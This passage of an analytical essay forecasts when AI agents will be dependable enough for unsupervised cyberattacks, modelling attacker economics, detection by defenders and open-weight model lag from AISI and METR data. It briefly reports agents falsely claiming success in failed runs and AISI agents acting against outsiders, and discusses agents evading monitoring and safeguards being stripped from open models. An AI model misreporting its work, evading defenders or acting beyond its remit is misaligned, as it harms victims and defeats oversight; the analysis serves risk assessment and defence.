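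Butler and Finelli then asked whether growth models could shorten the wait. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because testers find a fault by seeing it cause a failure, and this one would almost never do so. For the other five programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

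Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. If someone with no prior opinion watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. For the same chance of a billion hours, they would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing or already have strong reasons to trust it. The developers' past successes add only limited confidence. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, the estimated chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 93% after twelve successes.

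### Do attackers need proof?

An AI agent can be useful to criminals long before anyone could show that it is dependable. Aircraft makers need strong evidence of reliability before anyone boards because one failure can kill hundreds of people, but most attackers have no comparable reason to wait. A criminal with 1,000 possible targets needs only a rough estimate of the average success rate, and can tell from the proceeds whether the campaign is profitable.

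An intelligence service that feared a single harmful accident would have more reason to want proof that accidents are rare, but would struggle to get it. Showing that fewer than one run in 1,000 has a serious unintended effect takes 2,995 runs without one. The runs would have to match the conditions of the real operation, and somebody would have to notice every such effect. AISI took three days to notice its own agents acting against outsiders. A simulation can also differ from the real network in ways nobody has thought of, so even 2,995 clean runs might not be enough. Attackers can go ahead without proof, as Morris did, but the results can be very bad.

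Defenders who want to automate their responses need more proof, but they also have some advantages in collecting it. They can test a system on their own network by having it recommend actions without carrying them out. At 100 recommendations a day, a month without a mistake would show that the system is right at least 99.9% of the time. At that rate, it could still make the 37 mistakes a year calculated earlier. Showing that it makes fewer than one a year would take about three years without a mistake, and defenders would probably want to replace the model before then.

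## When would agents be dependable enough?

When AI agents become dependable enough to attack without supervision depends on the attacker, because a 5% success rate is plenty for some and useless to others. Some attackers have probably had good enough agents for a while, and others may have to wait years.

### What different campaigns need

Indiscriminate mass attacks require the least dependability from agents. If each run costs c and a success is worth G, the attack is profitable when the per-run success rate is above c/G. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for the cheapest open model it tested. If a success is worth $1,000, an attacker breaks even at a success rate of 8.5% with Opus and about 0.1% with the cheapest open model, although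 a weaker model will also succeed less often.

Human checking raises the break-even point. Suppose the attacker pays $5 to have a person check each reported success, and the agent reports success in 45% of failed runs, as in Advani's airline test. If 1% of runs succeed, about 46% of all runs need checking, which adds $2.28 to the average cost of a run. With the cheap model, a success then has to be worth $347 instead of $119. A cheap automatic check would remove most of this added expense.

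A targeted intrusion needs more, because a failure may alert the only victim the attacker wants. The earlier model of repeated attempts gives the chance of eventual success S when the defender notices a fraction d of failures. Solving it for the per-run success rate p gives:

p = Sd / (1 − S + Sd)

| Share of failures the defender notices | Per-run success rate needed for a 90% chance overall |
|---|---|
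| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% |

A long covert operation needs the most dependable agents. Suppose a spy wants to stay inside a network for a year and has an AI agent do one task a week, and the operation ends if any task fails. For a 90% chance of lasting the year, the agent has to succeed at 99.8% of its tasks. At 99%, the chance would be only 59%. With one task a month, about 99.1% would be enough.

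### Did unreliability ever hold back mass attacks?

Attacks on weakly protected targets probably don't require agents to be very dependable. WannaCry and NotPetya spread to many thousands of computers without any AI, and nobody checked their progress machine by machine. Even GPT-4's 7% success rate without a description of the flaw could be profitable for a criminal with many targets that cost little to attack, if it carried over from tests to real systems.

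The PHP flaws are the best counterexample. Fewer than one participant in 10,000 took the bitcoin from Pavur's server. At that rate, a success worth $1,000 justifies spending at most ten cents on each attempt. But many of the people who wrote the other exploits had no working method, which is a different problem from having a method that works one time in twenty.

Unreliability therefore seems never to have been a major limit on mass attacks against easy targets. The main obstacle to those attacks before 2026 was probably that agents couldn't do enough of the work at all. Trends in reliability matter more for targeted and covert campaigns.

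### How quickly are time horizons growing?

To estimate 80% horizons for cyber tasks, AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then fitted an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

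Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI said it could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and that its curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

METR's estimates cover mostly software tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons currently double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

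METR's doubling times have also shortened, partly because they depend on which tasks and years are included. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%. On the revised tasks, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, but every 89 days since 2024.

| Estimate | What it measures | Doubling time |
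|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 50% horizon, mostly software, 2019–2025 | 7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% horizons, cyber | 8 months |
| METR, January 2026 | 50% horizon, mostly software, since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% horizon, cyber, since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 50% horizon, mostly software | 3.6 months |

The horizons are less certain than their growth rates. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change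 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

### From an even chance to 99%

If an agent's failure rate is constant, a 27-hour horizon at 50% means a horizon of about 8.7 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%. Suppose an attacker wants 99% reliability on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, a little longer than AISI's estimate for its simulated company attack The Last Ones. The 99% horizon then has to grow 69-fold, which takes 6.1 doublings. That is 22 months at METR's latest pace and 29 months at AISI's 4.7-month pace. Counting from November 2026:

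| Success rate on a 27-hour task | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 4.7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | May 2027 | July 2027 |
| 90% | 2.7 | September 2027 | December 2027 |
| 99% | 6.1 | September 2028 | April 2029 |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | September 2029 | July 2030 |

These dates assume, among other things, that horizons at high success rates grow as fast as the 50% horizon. AISI's figures give some support for this, since its November 2025 figure for the horizon's doubling time was eight months at both 50% and 80% success. No such comparison exists for 99%.

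The assumption of a constant failure rate is less well supported. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is about 5.5, while a constant failure rate predicts 3.1. The Weibull curve that Ord now accepts, with k = 0.6, predicts 6.6. On that curve, today's best 99% horizon would be 84 seconds instead of 23 minutes, and reaching 27 hours would take 10.2 doublings. That moves the date to December 2029 at METR's doubling pace and November 2030 at AISI's.

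The choice of curve therefore matters more than most errors in the data. If all of METR's horizons were wrong by a factor of 2.3, or little more than one doubling, the date would move by only about four months. Changing the curve moves it by 15 months or more, and METR says its tasks can't show which curve is right at 99%.

The 23-minute figure also falls between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty. A tiny change in a model's success rate could therefore move its 99% horizon from one end of that range to the other. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so the rest of the extrapolation is less arbitrary.

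### Forecasts that disagree

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was soon estimated at 12 hours, though with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November estimate of 27 hours was close to her original forecast. However, the new tasks are harder, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

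The scenario *AI 2027* erred the other way, at least at first, by forecasting progress that was too fast. According to a reply to tdo, the scenario's accelerating curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The best model METR had measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours. If the ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons was the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would have been about one hour.

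Some of the same forecasters now expect AI to speed up its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They forecast that in 2027, unless development is deliberately slowed, a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers working without AI. If the doubling time halved a year from now, the 22-month estimate would shorten to 17 months, or April 2028. METR's 3.6-month figure may already include part of the speed-up, so it would be wrong to apply all of it again.

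Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such extrapolations greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He compares them with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal research tasks. A benchmark-based estimate for September 2026 gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes at 80% success.

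The 26.7 hours came from converting scores on a general index of AI ability, not from timing models on long tasks. The 8.7 hours calculated above from METR's November result is a fairer comparison, but it is still about 43 times OpenAI's figure, a gap of 5.4 doublings. If attacks resembled OpenAI's research, agents would reach a 99% success rate on 27-hour tasks around May 2030 at METR's pace, or later if Naam is right that progress in real work is slower.

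Attacks are probably more like benchmarks than research is, because breaking into a system usually has a definite goal, and Naam himself says benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. But real networks are messy too, and his figures are a good reason to distrust any date based on test scores alone.

### Do recent cyber results make the estimate too slow?

On undefended targets, agents are probably dependable enough already. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning the length of task it could complete 80% of the time. If that horizon had doubled every 4.7 months, a model released in April 2026 would have reached about 45 minutes. Mythos Preview, announced that month, never failed on AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI says that without its token limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon.

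Perfect scores on six tasks don't establish 99% reliability. In its later comparison of open and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts per task. If it did the same here, Mythos Preview succeeded 30 times in a row. That is enough to show a failure rate below about 10% on those tasks, but showing a rate below 1% would take 299 successes in a row. AISI's longest task is 12 hours, so the results don't show how quickly success falls on longer tasks.

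The longer ranges allow a rough comparison with METR's figure. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs on The Last Ones, which would take a person 20 hours. If the failure rate is constant, that 60% success rate implies a 50% horizon of 27 hours, with an interval of 12 to 74 hours. On the central estimate, Mythos Preview had therefore matched METR's November figure months earlier.

Results on Zero Energy suggest even faster progress. AISI has not said how long it would take a human, but if an expert would also need about 20 hours, a model with a 27-hour horizon would finish 60% of its runs and have about a one in 470 chance of finishing twelve in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra did finish twelve in a row. OpenAI placed both Astra models at "Critical", the top level of its scale for cyber capability, which describes what a model can do rather than how often it does it. Constantin reports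 that AISI considers its own results consistent with that decision.

Starting from the Zero Energy result instead of METR's 27 hours brings the date forward. How far depends on GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate, which twelve runs leave very uncertain:

| True success rate now | Time to reach 99%, doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 17 months | 22 months |
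| 90% | 12 months | 16 months |
| 95% | 8 months | 11 months |
| 99% | none | none |

Agents would therefore reach 99% between now and October 2028 for an attack of this length on an unwatched network. This range assumes that Zero Energy is typical of such networks, which is doubtful, partly because of the mistake in its settings.

### What active defence could change

AISI says its evidence does not show how these abilities will carry over to defended systems. An active defender adds another way for a run to fail. If an agent's own mistakes end the attack at a rate λ, and the defender ends it at a rate μ, the chance of completing an attack of length t is:

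S = e^(−(λ + μ)t)

All the doublings in the forecasts come from reducing λ. Even if λ fell to zero, the chance of success would still be e^(−μt). If a defender would stop half of all attacks of a certain length even when the agent made no mistakes, the agent's success rate on those attacks could not exceed 50%. The estimated dates for reaching 99% would then not apply.

The result is less favourable to defenders if they notice only the agent's mistakes. In the earlier example, an agent made 20 noticeable mistakes per run and the defender had a 5% chance of spotting each one, so the agent succeeded in 36% of runs. To succeed in 90%, it could make only two such mistakes per run. If mistakes halve whenever the time horizon doubles, reaching that level would take about 12 months at METR's pace. But defenders can improve in the meantime. If they doubled their chance of spotting each mistake every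 time the agent halved its mistakes, the agent's success rate would stay at about 35%.

It isn't clear that agents make fewer noticeable mistakes as their horizons grow. Irregular's scores for evasion barely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, though only Astra could solve Zero Energy. The anonymous wiki *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* quotes guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the current weaknesses of AI attackers, including results that differ widely between runs and activity that sets off alerts where monitoring is effective. According to the quoted guidance, these "aren't permanent barriers", and AI has already improved rapidly in these areas.

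There is therefore no useful estimate yet of when agents would be dependable enough for a targeted or covert attack on a well-monitored organisation. The forecasts above apply much better to attacks on a small organisation whose network nobody monitors.

### When could anyone download such a model?

The strongest models are closed, so people can use them only through the developer, which can monitor users and close their accounts. This makes closed models less reliable for a long operation. Anthropic, for example, shut out the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign. Attackers who run an open-weight model themselves avoid this risk, and they can also remove the model's safeguards.

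In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open model at the time, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On The Last Ones, which tests long attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treated the long-attack result as weaker evidence because it had few ranges, but dependability matters most in long attacks.

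Other figures that month made the gap look wider. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported on a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. But a difference in scores doesn't translate directly into a lag in months, and Moonshot released a stronger version in October.

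AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model matched the closed model, released in June, on three ranges with better security than The Last Ones. Moonshot published its model's weights in November, five months after the closed model appeared, and AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same. Neither model could finish AISI's hardest range, presumably Zero Energy. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company reduced the amount of hacking data before releasing the weights. This may have slowed the model's progress, but the model was no further behind than AISI had earlier estimated.

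If the delay stays at four to seven months, an open model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. With the same delay added to the constant-rate estimate of September 2028 to April 2029, an open model would complete 99% of 27-hour tasks between January and November 2029. AISI warned in July that open models might not repeat the largest recent jumps in closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results weaken that reason to expect a long delay, but they cover only one model.

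Current open models are well short of 99%. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded three times in ten on a small company network, at about $42 per successful run. The network had baseline protections, including antivirus software on every machine. A 30% success rate is far more than a mass attack needs, but it would give an attacker a 90% chance against one chosen target only if the defender noticed fewer than about 5% of the failures.
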